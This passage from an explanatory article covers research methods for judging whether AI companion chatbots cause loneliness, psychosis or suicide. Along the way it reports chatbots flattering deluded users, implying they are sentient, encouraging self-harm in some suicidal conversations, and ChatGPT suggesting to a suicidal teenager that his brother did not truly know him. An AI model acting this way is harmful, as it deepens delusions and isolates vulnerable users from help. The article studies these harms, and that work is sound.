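| When follow-up starts | The day of assignment | The day of installation |
| Whom to count | Everyone assigned, including those who quit | Everyone who installed either app, including those who quit |
| What to measure | Loneliness after six months | Loneliness after six months |

People who use the diary app make a better comparison group than people who use no app, because people who install a diary app may also be going through a bad time. The two groups were not assigned at random, so researchers would still need to match them on earlier loneliness, age and whatever else they can measure.

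Much of the value of following users over time depends on tracking them from when they start. Observational studies once suggested that hormone therapy after menopause protected women from heart disease, but a large randomized trial found a higher risk, especially soon after women started. The results differed partly because the observational studies included many women who had already taken hormones for years, a group that often no longer included women who had a heart attack soon after starting. When Hernán and his colleagues reanalysed one of the observational studies as if it were a trial, counting women from the time they started, the results came much closer to the trial's.

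The Character.AI cohort has a similar problem. Participants had to have used the app for more than a month, which excluded anyone who deleted it after a terrible first fortnight. About half had used it for more than a year. Yuan and colleagues had the same problem, since people who tried Replika briefly and left were unlikely to write "my Replika".

### Testing for effects that can't exist

A negative control is a comparison in which the exposure can't have an effect, so any difference must come from bias or chance. In research on flu vaccines, for example, vaccinated older people were much less likely to die in winter than unvaccinated older people. The epidemiologist Lisa Jackson and her colleagues found that the vaccinated group was also much less likely to die before the flu season began, when the vaccine couldn't yet have protected them from flu. Healthier people were more likely to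 get vaccinated, and the usual adjustments hadn't corrected for this.

Yuan and colleagues could run a similar check by counting posts about a parent's serious illness. Replika can't cause such an illness, so if these posts increased more among Replika users than among matched non-users, the users were either going through more family crises or had become more willing to write about their private lives. Either explanation would probably also account for some of the increase in loneliness.

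In a cohort, researchers can also check whether next year's chatbot use is associated with this year's loneliness. Next year's use can't cause this year's loneliness, so a strong association would mean that lonely people take up chatbots or that something else causes both. It wouldn't prove that chatbots are harmless, because lonely people could take them up and then get lonelier. Finding no association with a negative control is reassuring only if the suspected bias would have produced one. If the worry is that break-ups lead to both chatbot use and loneliness, broken legs would be a poor control, because break-ups don't usually cause them.

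### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

Researchers can never measure every possible confounder, but they can calculate how strong a hidden one would need to be to explain the observed link. This method was used in the dispute over smoking and lung cancer, where nobody could randomly assign people to smoke for thirty years. Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics, had suggested that genes might cause people both to smoke and to develop cancer. In 1959, the statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues responded by calculating how strong such a hidden cause would need to be.

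Smokers were about nine times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer. Cornfield and his colleagues showed that if smoking was harmless and a gene explained the whole difference, the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. To see why, let the gene multiply the risk of cancer by k, and let p₁ and p₀ be the shares of smokers and non-smokers who carry it. The ratio of their risks is then

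[1 + (k − 1)p₁] ÷ [1 + (k − 1)p₀]

Even if k is enormous, this can't exceed p₁ ÷ p₀. The gene would therefore have to be at least nine times as common in smokers as in non-smokers, and nobody knew of any gene like that. If 10% of non-smokers had it, at least 90% of smokers would need to have it. If 20% of non-smokers had it, 180% of smokers would need to have it, which is impossible.

Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding later developed this idea into the E-value. It starts from the risk ratio (RR), which is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among others. Suppose a hidden factor is u times as common among users of a companion as among non-users, and multiplies the risk of the outcome by v. The largest risk ratio it could produce by itself is

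u × v ÷ (u + v − 1)

The E-value is the strength the factor would need if u and v were equal. Setting both to E and solving E² ÷ (2E − 1) = RR gives

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

If companion users are 1.5 times as likely as similar non-users to become severely lonely, the E-value is 1.5 + √(1.5 × 0.5), or about 2.4. This means a hidden factor could explain the whole result if it were 2.4 times as common among users and made severe loneliness 2.4 times as likely, but not if both links were weaker. For smoking, with a risk ratio of 9, the E-value is about 17.5.

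The two links don't have to be equally strong. If a recent break-up were four times as common among users as among non-users and doubled the risk of severe loneliness, it could produce a risk ratio of up to 4 × 2 ÷ 5 = 1.6, more than enough to explain the ratio of 1.5. The actual figure depends on how common break-ups are. If 40% of users and 10% of non-users had recently had one, the ratio would be 1.4 ÷ 1.1, or about 1.27. That would leave a ratio of 1.5 ÷ 1.27, or about 1.18, to attribute to the companion.

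An E-value doesn't show whether such a factor exists, so researchers have to judge that from what they know about the subject. It also applies only to confounding, not to dropout or a wrong starting date. Researchers should also calculate it for the end of the confidence interval closer to no effect. If the interval around 1.5 runs from 1.1 to 2.0, the E-value for the lower end is only 1.4, so a hidden factor of that strength could make the result compatible with no effect.

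Small effects are especially vulnerable to unmeasured confounding. By VanderWeele and Ding's approximation, a difference of 0.1 SD corresponds to a risk ratio of about 1.1 and an E-value of about 1.4. The total of about 0.06 SD in the Character.AI cohort has an E-value of roughly 1.3. Recent unemployment, a break-up or worsening depression could easily be that strongly associated with both heavy chatbot use and unhappiness.

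## How can rare and severe harms such as suicide and psychosis be studied?

In a cohort of about 1,200 people, like the one that followed Character.AI users, researchers would expect roughly one suicide every nine years. Most of the evidence on suicide and psychosis therefore comes from people whose cases reached a court, a newspaper or a psychiatrist. These cases are often persuasive because they include the person's conversations with the chatbot. But a researcher who has only cases of harm can't tell whether chatbots have made that harm more common.

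### Two thousand deaths a week

About 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, and about 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT had no effect on suicide and its users were at average risk, the expected number of deaths among them would be

1,200,000,000 × (9 ÷ 100,000) ÷ 52 ≈ 2,077 a week

If only 5% of the ChatGPT users who die by suicide each week had told it about their despair, about 100 families a week could find such a conversation on a relative's phone. These figures are rough, because suicide rates vary with age and country and ChatGPT's users aren't representative of the world's population. Still, many people would die by suicide soon after talking to a chatbot even if it had no effect on anyone, so such cases alone don't show that ChatGPT raises the suicide rate.

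It doesn't show that ChatGPT is safe either. If ChatGPT raised its users' risk by 5%, about 100 more of them would die each week, and if it lowered their risk by 5%, about 100 fewer would. Journalists would find many tragic cases either way.

The calculation also can't show what happened in an individual case. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. PolitiFact quotes transcripts in which Adam called ChatGPT his only friend, except perhaps for his brother. The chatbot replied that his brother had met only the version of Adam that Adam let him see, while it had seen his darkest thoughts and was still his friend. A court can consider whether that reply drew him away from someone who might have helped, and whether OpenAI should have prevented it, without knowing whether suicide is more common among ChatGPT users. But the transcripts can't show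 that Adam would have lived if he had never used ChatGPT.

News reports are a poor guide to how often these harms occur. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026), a review in *JMIR Mental Health*, found 71 articles about 36 cases through Google News. Of the 61 articles with a clear outcome, 35 reported a suicide. These figures count articles, so a death covered by six newspapers counts six times. At least 42 articles mentioned a lawsuit, only 4 discussed another explanation for what had happened, and just one relied mainly on police or medical documents. Among articles about minors, 19 of 21 described a death, compared with 17 of 35 about adults. That difference probably reflects which cases editors choose to cover and which ones families take to court.

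Dupré (2026) reports in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing* that another review in the same journal links emotional relationships with chatbots to addiction-like attachment and self-harm. The article's headline makes the stronger claim that chatbots "appear to be causing" serious harm. But the review draws on existing research, so it can't supply a comparison that the original studies lack.

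### What psychiatrists have described

Doctors can report details that newspapers usually lack, such as a diagnosis and a list of medicines. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman who had never had psychosis. After a long stretch without sleep, she began asking ChatGPT to help her find a digital version of her dead brother. It warned her that it could never replace him, but it also told her that she wasn't crazy and was "at the edge of something". Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital. She recovered, went back to the chatbot, and three months later became psychotic again.

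In drug safety, a reaction that disappears when a patient stops a medicine and returns when they restart it is much better evidence that the medicine caused it than a single reaction is. Other things also changed in her case, so it fits this pattern less well than it first appears to.

| | First episode | Recovery | Second episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot use | Heavy | Interrupted | Heavy again |
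| Sleep | Very little | Medication when needed | Very little |
| Prescribed stimulant | Taking it | Paused | Taking it again |
| Antipsychotic | None | Taking it | Stopped |

All four changed together, so nobody can say which mattered. Karthik Sarma, one of the psychiatrists who described the case, gave three possible explanations to UCSF (2026). Heavy chatbot use might be a symptom of psychosis, as frequent showers are a sign of mania in one of his patients. It might trigger psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. Or it might make an illness that was already developing start sooner or become more severe. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, he says a chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis in someone with no underlying vulnerability, though this isn't certain.

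The order of events differs from case to case. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who began spending most evenings with a chatbot after doctors had already diagnosed psychosis. This increase in use can't have caused his illness, though it may have made treatment harder. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who sent a chatbot thousands of messages, starting three months before she arrived at an emergency department. That order fits better with the chatbot being a trigger, but she also had a fever and a week of total insomnia. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* concludes that the chatbot reinforced the patient's beliefs but was not the main cause of his illness.

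Collecting more reports helps only if each one describes a different patient. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) analysed 35 "reported instances" of psychotic symptoms after AI use, but some of these are commentaries or reviews.

### Nineteen people and 391,562 messages

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study, is the closest look at such conversations so far. The researchers obtained the chat logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Many came from a support group, and some had already appeared in the press. One had died by suicide. A language model labelled every message using a list of 28 behaviours, and its labels agreed with the researchers' majority judgement 78% of the time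 in a test sample.

The chatbots flattered or affirmed their users in more than 70% of messages and implied that they were sentient in 21%. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages, and two researchers checked each one by hand. The chatbots soon discouraged self-harm or referred the user to help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. Other figures are less dependable because the paper gives both 17% and 33% for how often the chatbots encouraged violent thoughts, and reports romantic messages from 15 users in one place and from all 19 in another.

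These logs show that chatbots said dangerous things to people in serious trouble. They can't show which of those things caused harm, because Moore and colleagues left out logs without signs of delusion and had no comparison group. If chatbots also flatter in 70% of their messages to equally heavy users who stay well, flattery alone doesn't explain who becomes deluded. In the logs, conversations lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message. The romance may have kept people talking, or people may turn romantic in conversations they already want to continue.

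*DelusionEval* (2026) tests newer chatbots by having them reply to 677 conversation histories cut from the transcripts of 18 such users. The models still showed the behaviours associated with delusional spirals. The comparison between products is fair because every model receives the same histories, but the test can't measure whether the replies harm or help users, since no user is present.

### Searching hospital records

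Hospital records cover many more people, including those who would never contact a journalist. Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues searched the records of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", including common misspellings. The words appeared in the notes of 126 patients. Two researchers read these notes and judged that chatbot use might have contributed to symptoms, most often delusions, in 38 cases. Another 32 patients seemed to use chatbots constructively, for instance to understand their illness or for company.

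The figure of 38 out of 54,000, about 0.07%, doesn't measure the risk of using a chatbot because nobody had systematically asked the patients about chatbots. The researchers don't know how many patients used one or how many harmful cases went unrecorded. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the cases the tip of the iceberg, while the researchers stress that they haven't shown a direct causal link. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, omits this caution and states that chatbot use "directly led to" worsening illness and suicides. Counting such entries as confirmed cases would treat the database's interpretation as evidence.

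*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Among 215,712 patients, the search found 73 with a psychotic disorder and relevant mentions of AI in their notes. A chatbot seemed to have made the psychosis worse in 28 of them. Another 17 had used AI for neutral purposes such as finding recipes, and the remaining 28 had delusions about AI but no record of using a chatbot.

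Of the patients whose psychosis a chatbot seemed to have worsened, 61% were in their first episode, compared with 18% of the neutral users. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. Doctors may also ask more questions when a patient first becomes psychotic, and so be more likely to learn about chatbot use. The comparison includes only patients whose doctors wrote about AI, so it can't show whether chatbot users develop psychosis more often than other people.

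The researchers also note that 24 of the 28 interactions appeared in the records after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. That period covers 57% of the months they searched, so about 16 would be expected if the rate were constant. The excess could come from GPT-4o's flattery, but it could also be because more people were using chatbots by then and more doctors had heard of "AI psychosis".

For *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) screened 3,137 articles and kept 119 that dealt with harm. Only seven focused on AI psychosis. Six of those were conceptual, and in the seventh, researchers tested chatbots on simulated users. Diel and colleagues found no randomized trials of harm, and they consider such trials often unethical. They excluded articles about benefits, so the review can't be used to weigh harms against benefits.

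### Starting with people who became ill

In a case-control study, researchers start with people who already have the illness (the cases), choose similar people without it (the controls), and compare what both groups did beforehand. This way, they don't have to follow an enormous number of people until a few become ill.

Suppose researchers recruit 300 people entering hospital with a first episode of psychosis and 900 healthy people, three matched to each patient by age, sex and district. They record each patient's chatbot use in the month before the first symptoms, and the three matched people's use in the same month.

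| | Heavy use | Little or no use |
|---|---|---|
| People with psychosis | 60 | 240 |
| Controls | 90 | 810 |

The odds of heavy use are 60 ÷ 240 = 0.25 among the patients and 90 ÷ 810 = 0.11 among the controls, so the odds ratio is 2.25. When an illness is rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the risks. Heavy users would be about 2.25 times as likely as other people to develop psychosis, although the researchers studied only 1,200 people.

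The answer depends on choosing the controls well. Volunteers from a technology forum would use chatbots more than the district as a whole, which would make chatbots look safer. Relying on families' memories could also bias the comparison, because a family searching for an explanation will remember the nights their son spent with a chatbot, while a healthy man's family may never have noticed his. Researchers should therefore take usage data from phone or account records in both groups.

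Confounding also remains a problem. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2025) surveyed 1,003 young American adults and found that those at higher risk of psychosis used AI more heavily. If their vulnerability preceded their heavy use, it could produce an odds ratio above 1 even if chatbots were harmless.

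### Comparing people with themselves

Some designs use each person as their own control, which removes the effect of lasting differences between people, as the within-person models used in cohorts do. In a case-crossover study, researchers compare the period just before an event with an earlier period in the same person's life. The epidemiologist Malcolm Maclure proposed this design in 1991 for finding the triggers of heart attacks.

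Researchers could compare the chatbot use of 200 people who survived a suicide attempt in the week before the attempt with their use in a week two months earlier. People who used chatbots heavily in both weeks, or in neither, provide no information about a trigger. If 50 people used them heavily only in the week before the attempt and 20 only in the earlier week, the odds ratio is 50 ÷ 20 = 2.5.

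Part of the ratio of 2.5 could come from a general rise in chatbot use. To check, the researchers could examine the same two weeks among people who did not attempt suicide. If 24 of them used a chatbot heavily only in the later week and 20 only in the earlier one, the trend alone gives a ratio of 1.2. Dividing 2.5 by 1.2 to remove the trend leaves about 2.1.

The length of the period researchers examine matters too. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. Researchers would miss most of that drift if they looked only at the last day, but if they looked at the last six months, they might include time when the person was still well.

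For illnesses that come and go, researchers can use a self-controlled case series, which Paddy Farrington developed to study vaccine safety. For example, researchers might follow 100 people with bipolar disorder for a year in which each person uses a chatbot heavily for two months. If the group has 40 manic episodes during those 200 person-months and 100 during the other 1,000, the rates are 0.2 and 0.1 per person-month, so episodes are twice as common during heavy use.

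This design works badly for suicide because the person has no later months to compare. A psychiatric admission can also distort the comparison if staff take the patient's phone away. The case-crossover design avoids both problems by using only the time before the harm. Neither design, like cohort studies, removes the effect of a passing event such as a break-up.

### Trigger or early symptom?

A burst of chatbot use just before a crisis is especially hard to interpret, because the developing crisis may have caused the use. People becoming manic sleep less and talk more, and a chatbot will answer at night when friends are asleep. Someone developing a delusion may also want to discuss it with a listener who seems to agree. All the designs above are open to this kind of reverse causation, which drug researchers call protopathic bias. For example, a painkiller can appear to cause cancer because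 patients take it for pain from an undiagnosed tumour.

Researchers can reduce the error by counting back from the first symptom instead of the hospital admission, since psychosis often develops for months before anyone treats it. They can also exclude the most recent use. If the odds ratio for heavy use were 4 in the week before the first recorded symptom, 1.5 a month before and 1 six months before, use probably rose as the illness developed. If the ratio were already 2 six months before, early symptoms would be a less likely explanation for the heavy use, although a long-standing vulnerability could still explain the association.

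Timing alone can't show whether heavy chatbot use was an early symptom or a trigger that works within days, because either would produce a burst of use shortly before the crisis. The content of the conversations may help. Suppose a user who had been sleeping normally asked for help with a physics essay, the chatbot told him he had made a historic discovery, and he began writing all night only after that. In that case, the chatbot use looks more like a trigger. If he was already sleepless and convinced of his discovery when he first described it to the chatbot, the use looks more like an aggravating factor or a symptom. Researchers should have clinicians date the first symptom without seeing the chatbot's replies, so that an alarming reply doesn't influence their judgement.

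Researchers can also check whether a chatbot contributes to these harms by studying changes that users didn't choose, such as an update that makes the chatbot more flattering. An illness can make someone use a chatbot more, but it doesn't affect when the company releases an update.

The group at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) is planning a study with Stanford that could provide some of this information. The researchers are inviting psychiatric patients to donate their chat logs and will compare the logs with the patients' treatment records. If a patient's logs cover several episodes, the researchers could compare the weeks before each episode with that patient's healthy months. They couldn't estimate how much chatbot use changes a person's chance of becoming a patient unless they also studied people from outside the clinics.

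### Registers and inquiries after a death

In the Nordic countries, every resident has an identity number that links records of hospital visits, prescriptions and causes of death. Researchers there can find nearly everybody who enters hospital with psychosis or dies by suicide, without relying on relatives to come forward. However, these records don't include chatbot use.

Volunteers could agree in advance to let researchers link their accounts to death registers. If 200,000 adults did so for five years, at a suicide rate of 10 per 100,000 a year, about 100 would die by suicide. If a tenth of the volunteers were heavy users, they would account for about 10 of these deaths if use had no effect, or about 20 if it doubled the risk. Researchers would need to read only about 500 private logs, those of the people who died and of four similar living volunteers for each of them. This is a case-control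 study inside a cohort, and because the volunteers consent in advance, researchers wouldn't have to ask grieving families for consent. People in despair may be less willing to join, though, so there could be fewer deaths than expected.

Where no such records exist, researchers can conduct a psychological autopsy, a structured inquiry after each suicide. Edwin Shneidman and his colleagues developed the method in Los Angeles in the 1950s to help the coroner classify uncertain deaths. Interviewers ask relatives, friends and doctors the same questions about the person's last months, and combine the answers with medical records.

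For chatbots, the interviews need to cover how much the person used one, what they used it for, and whether they saw less of other people. Relatives often won't know, so researchers would also need the family's permission to read the chat logs. In the case reported in Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), interviews alone would have missed the most important conversations.

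An inquiry into suicides alone would lack a comparison group, as the Stanford transcripts do. If 40% of the young people who died had confided in a chatbot, that share could be alarmingly high or typical of young people. Researchers could ask the same questions about young people who died in accidents, whose families are also grieving and searching their memories. They would also need to examine the phones in both groups, because a family has more reason to read old conversations after a suicide than after a car crash.

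### Reports of suspected harm

Medicine regulators also collect reports from doctors, patients and manufacturers who suspect that a drug has done harm. Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after thalidomide caused birth defects in thousands of babies. People can report a suspicion without proof, and the regulator looks across the reports for patterns that no single doctor could see.

One common test is whether a particular harm makes up an unusually large share of a product's reports. The example below applies this test to an imaginary companion app.

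| | Companion app | Other chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of psychosis | 30 | 50 |
| Reports of other problems | 270 | 950 |
| Users | 10 million | 5 million |

Psychosis accounts for 30 ÷ 300 = 10% of the app's reports and 50 ÷ 1,000 = 5% of the others', so the proportional reporting ratio is 2. A regulator would treat this as a signal to investigate. The calculation doesn't require the number of users, which regulators often don't have.

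But comparing reports per user, instead of the share of all reports that mention psychosis, can reverse the conclusion. The app has 3 reports of psychosis per million users and the other chatbots have 10. Psychosis made up a larger share of the app's reports only because its users complained less about everything else. Even the rates per user are unreliable if a lawsuit or television programme has encouraged the users of one product to report. To estimate risk, researchers need to know how many people used each chatbot, for how long, and what share of the harmful events was reported.

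Even reports of harm from chatbots are scarce. Psychiatric Times (2025) published an early list of these harms. Its compilers called it anecdotal because nobody was monitoring the harms systematically. Reiter notes in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* that many countries require reports of harm from medicines and medical devices, but he knew of no comparable rule for chatbots in spring 2026. People can send stories to the AI Incident Database or the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who say AI has harmed them, but most people have never heard of either.

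New laws on AI companions only partly fill this gap. California's will require companies to report each year how often they refer users to crisis services and how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts, which they must measure with evidence-based methods. The reports will go to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. The law limits the reports to this information and forbids personal details, so they won't include deaths, hospital admissions or the number of users. New York's law doesn't require companies to report how often they refer users to crisis services.

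Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymized records of harmful and borderline events with independent researchers and health authorities. Borderline events include people who came close to a crisis and recovered, and these people could serve as a comparison. Researchers would still need to link the records to hospital and death registers before they could calculate a risk.

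## How should conflicting evidence be combined, and how much is enough to act?

Even if researchers linked chatbot records to hospital and death registers, a company could object that its heaviest users were already ill. Scientists who blamed lung cancer on smoking faced a similar objection in the 1950s. Since they couldn't run a trial, they had to combine several kinds of imperfect evidence.

### Proving that smoking causes lung cancer

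Lung cancer deaths in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947, and better diagnosis probably explained only part of the increase. In a study published in 1950, the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill interviewed 709 lung cancer patients and 709 similar patients with other illnesses. Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 other men, which gives an odds ratio of about 14 for smoking.

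The interviewers usually knew who had cancer and might have questioned those patients harder. But doctors later found that some supposed cancer patients didn't have the disease, and their smoking habits resembled those of the patients without cancer. To rule out faulty memories as well, Doll and Hill wrote to Britain's doctors in 1951, recorded the smoking habits of about 40,000 of them, and then tracked their deaths. Over the next ten years, lung cancer killed 0.07 in every 1,000 non-smoking men a year, and 2.27 in every 1,000 who smoked at least 25 cigarettes a day.

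Ronald Fisher, who was a paid consultant to tobacco manufacturers, wasn't convinced. Besides blaming genes, he suggested that early cancer might irritate the lungs and make people want to smoke. He also pointed out that the cancer patients in the hospital study reported inhaling slightly less often than the other smokers, which is odd if smoke causes the disease.

It took several kinds of evidence to answer the objections to the claim that smoking causes lung cancer, because no single study answered them all. A gene might explain why smokers got more cancer than non-smokers, although Cornfield had shown that it would have to be implausibly common among smokers. But a population's genes change far too slowly to explain a fifteenfold rise in lung cancer deaths within 25 years. Traffic fumes might explain the rise, but not why doctors who smoked got more lung cancer than doctors who didn't.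 Early cancer was unlikely to have led the doctors to smoke, because most of them had started decades before they fell ill. And when many of them gave up, lung cancer deaths among doctors fell compared with those among other men.

The result on inhaling remained odd, though people may be poor judges of how deeply they inhale. Much later, a study of Nordic twins found that in identical pairs where only one twin had smoked, the smoker was about five times as likely to get lung cancer, despite having the same genes. Each rival explanation could account for some of these findings, but only smoking could account for nearly all.

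### Hill's viewpoints, applied to companions

*The Environment and disease* (Hill, 1965) lists nine things to consider before calling an association a cause: strength, consistency, specificity, timing, dose, plausibility, coherence with other knowledge, experiment and analogy. Hill called them viewpoints and didn't think any of them could settle the matter alone. According to *Association or causation* (Lucas and McMichael), one of his closest colleagues described the list as an "aid to thought".

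Of the viewpoints, specificity is almost useless here because loneliness has many causes, and plausibility is little help because people can find a plausible story for either benefit or harm. Timing is more useful, but the evidence on companions is mixed. In Folk and Dunn's surveys, social use of chatbots came before feelings of isolation, and isolation also came before chatbot use.

The effects of heavier use are hard to interpret when people choose how much to use a chatbot. In the month-long trial by OpenAI and MIT, heavier users had worse outcomes, perhaps because people having a bad month talked to ChatGPT more. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned how warm the AI was, not how long people used it, and found no average difference in emotional health. Harm also may not rise steadily with use. Twenty minutes a day might comfort someone with few friends, while four hours might keep them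 from making more. A researcher who fitted a straight line to such data could find no effect.

Hill thought that stopping an exposure could provide the strongest evidence. The result was easy to interpret for smoking, because the cravings that follow quitting are easy to distinguish from lung cancer. It is harder to interpret for an AI companion, because the harm of using it and the pain of losing it can both appear as loneliness on the same questionnaire. People in the trial by Zhao and colleagues felt slightly less lonely during two weeks without AI, but few of them had used it for company.

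The trial results are inconsistent, differing even in direction. The evidence on companions is also unlikely ever to be as strong as the evidence on smoking. The heaviest smokers among the doctors died of lung cancer at about 30 times the rate of non-smokers, whereas an effect of 0.1 SD, typical of the chatbot trials, corresponds to a risk ratio of about 1.1. Hill was more cautious about heart disease than about lung cancer, because smokers died of it at most about twice as often as non-smokers, and he found it much easier to imagine that something else in smokers' lives explained a difference of that size.

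A chatbot may also change several times in a year, whereas cigarettes changed slowly enough that Doll and Hill could treat ten years of smoking as a single exposure.

### Comparing methods that fail in different ways

When effects are small, researchers need another way to choose between rival explanations. In *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017) recommend triangulation, which means comparing results from methods whose main sources of error are largely unrelated. The methods must address the same causal question, and researchers must allow for how long people were exposed. They should also state each method's likely errors and, where possible, the direction in which those errors would bias the result. Ideally, they write this down before seeing the results, because it is tempting to find faults only in studies one dislikes.

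The table applies this to whether using a chatbot makes people lonelier.

| Method | Likely direction of error | Result for users |
|---|---|---|
| Rating loneliness right after a chat (De Freitas and colleagues) | Towards benefit, because the relief may fade | Less lonely |
| Trials of two or three weeks (Li and colleagues, Guingrich and Graziano) | Towards no effect, because small, short trials miss small or slow effects | No clear difference from journaling or word games |
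| Inviting people to chat for a month (Fréget and colleagues) | Towards harm, because people knew their group and had to discuss their worries | Lonelier |
| Going without AI for two weeks (Zhao and colleagues) | Towards harm if people expected a break to help, towards no effect if attached users stayed away | Lonelier than those who stopped |
| One-off survey (Gallup) | Towards harm, because lonely people look for company | Lonelier |
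| Four surveys in a year (Folk and Dunn) | Towards harm, because a bad period can cause both use and isolation | More isolated on one question, no clear loss of connection on a broader scale |
| Matching Replika users with non-users (Yuan and colleagues) | Towards harm, because people often start during a crisis | More posts about loneliness |

The table leaves out the studies of Replika's update and GPT-4o's withdrawal because they address a different question, the effect of losing a companion.

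Five of the seven rows point towards harm, but they are not all independent. The last three share a weakness, because people who were already struggling may have been more likely to turn to a chatbot. More studies with this weakness would add little. *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports a new Common Sense Media survey that ties the way children use chatbots to their mental health, but unhappy children may just use chatbots differently.

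Suppose chatbots have no effect on loneliness, but lonely people are more likely to use them, which makes every survey overstate the effect by 0.10 SD. If chance adds a typical error of 0.05 SD to each survey, one survey has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.00 to 0.20. Pooling ten such surveys narrows the interval to between 0.07 and 0.13, so the estimate looks far more certain even though it is still about 0.10 SD too high.

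Different calculations on the same data don't solve the problem either. Lawlor and colleagues point out that the same poor measurements and hidden confounders can distort regression, matching and difference-in-differences. Yuan and colleagues used matching and difference-in-differences, but both rely on Reddit posts. If Replika users became more willing to write about loneliness without feeling lonelier, both calculations would be wrong in the same direction.

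The two larger randomized trials are better evidence because lonely people's preference for chatbots can't explain their results. But participants in both knew which group they were in and may have expected AI to be bad for them, and both trials tested AI in general more than companions. A finding of harm would be more convincing if it came from a method that tends to hide harm. For example, researchers could follow people who had already used a companion happily for a year. If they still became lonelier than similar people who had used a diary app just as happily, the loss of unhappy users before the study began couldn't explain the result.

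*A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* recommends choosing complementary methods in advance and running them together. Researchers studying AI companions could use the same loneliness questionnaire in a trial, a cohort study and a staggered product release. Because the questions would be the same, they could be more confident that any disagreement in the results came from the methods.

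### Findings that expire

Even studies that agree may describe a product that no longer exists. Ibrahim and colleagues ran all their chatbots on GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since withdrawn from ChatGPT. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who study how AI affects people's performance in areas such as biology and software engineering, nearly always through randomized trials. The experts said that companies can change a model during a study without telling the researchers. One expert, while preparing a cybersecurity experiment, noticed that a supposedly unchanged model had started refusing more requests.

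If everyone in a trial gets an update at the same time, the comparison between groups is still fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. If only some participants get it, people in the same group are no longer receiving the same treatment. Paskov and colleagues classed only this problem, out of the nine the experts raised, as specific to systems built on language models. People also change, and one expert said that if a study were repeated six months later, the same people would be more used to AI and so likely to perform differently.

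These experts study performance rather than loneliness, but the problem is probably worse for slow harms, because a study long enough to show somebody losing her friends will probably span several updates, while an update is unlikely during a one-hour persuasion task.

Paskov and colleagues suggest that companies guarantee researchers a fixed version of a model for the length of a study and label every version clearly. One of their experts recommends using phased product releases as natural experiments. At a minimum, researchers should record the model version and settings for every conversation, so that others can tell which product a result applies to.

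Short studies repeated at regular intervals would also help, especially if they included a frozen version of the chatbot for comparison. Every three months, researchers could randomly assign new volunteers to the current chatbot, the frozen one or none. In an invented example, users of both chatbots are 0.3 points lonelier than non-users in March. By September, the gap is still 0.3 for the frozen chatbot but has grown to 0.9 for the current one. The company has probably made its product worse. If both gaps had grown to 0.9, a change in the users or the world around them would be the likelier cause. This design can't detect harm that takes a year to develop, so it would have to run alongside a cohort study.

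Researchers can also test chatbot features instead of brands. A finding about Replika may be out of date after one update, but a finding about guilt-inducing goodbyes applies, at least roughly, to any chatbot that uses them. Kirk and colleagues tested warmth this way. But features may interact. Flattery, for example, may be harmless unless the chatbot remembers its user's secrets. Researchers can check for this by randomizing both features, so that some people get neither, some get only one and some get both.

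### How much evidence is enough?

Hill argued that the amount of evidence we require should depend on the action we are considering. He would have restricted a drug for morning sickness on slight evidence, because little would be lost if the suspicion was wrong. But he wanted very strong evidence before making people give up the cigarettes, fats and sugar they enjoyed.

A simple rule captures the idea:

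probability of harm needed to justify a measure = cost of the measure ÷ harm it would prevent if the suspicion is right

Suppose break reminders would reduce users' total well-being by 2 points but prevent 40 points of harm if AI companions are dangerous. The reminders are worth introducing if the chance of danger is above 5%. A ban that would reduce well-being by 30 points and prevent 60 points of harm is worth introducing only if that chance is above 50%. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but this comparison shows how two people can agree about the evidence and still disagree about a ban, because one of them thinks it would hurt lonely teenagers more.

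**A warning label** costs little and can be worded to reflect uncertainty. The first American cigarette packets with a health warning, in 1966, said only that smoking "may be hazardous". American courts can still reject a mandatory label when the science is disputed, because it forces a company to speak. In 2023, a federal appeals court blocked California's cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate, partly because most regulators didn't share the state's view of the risk.

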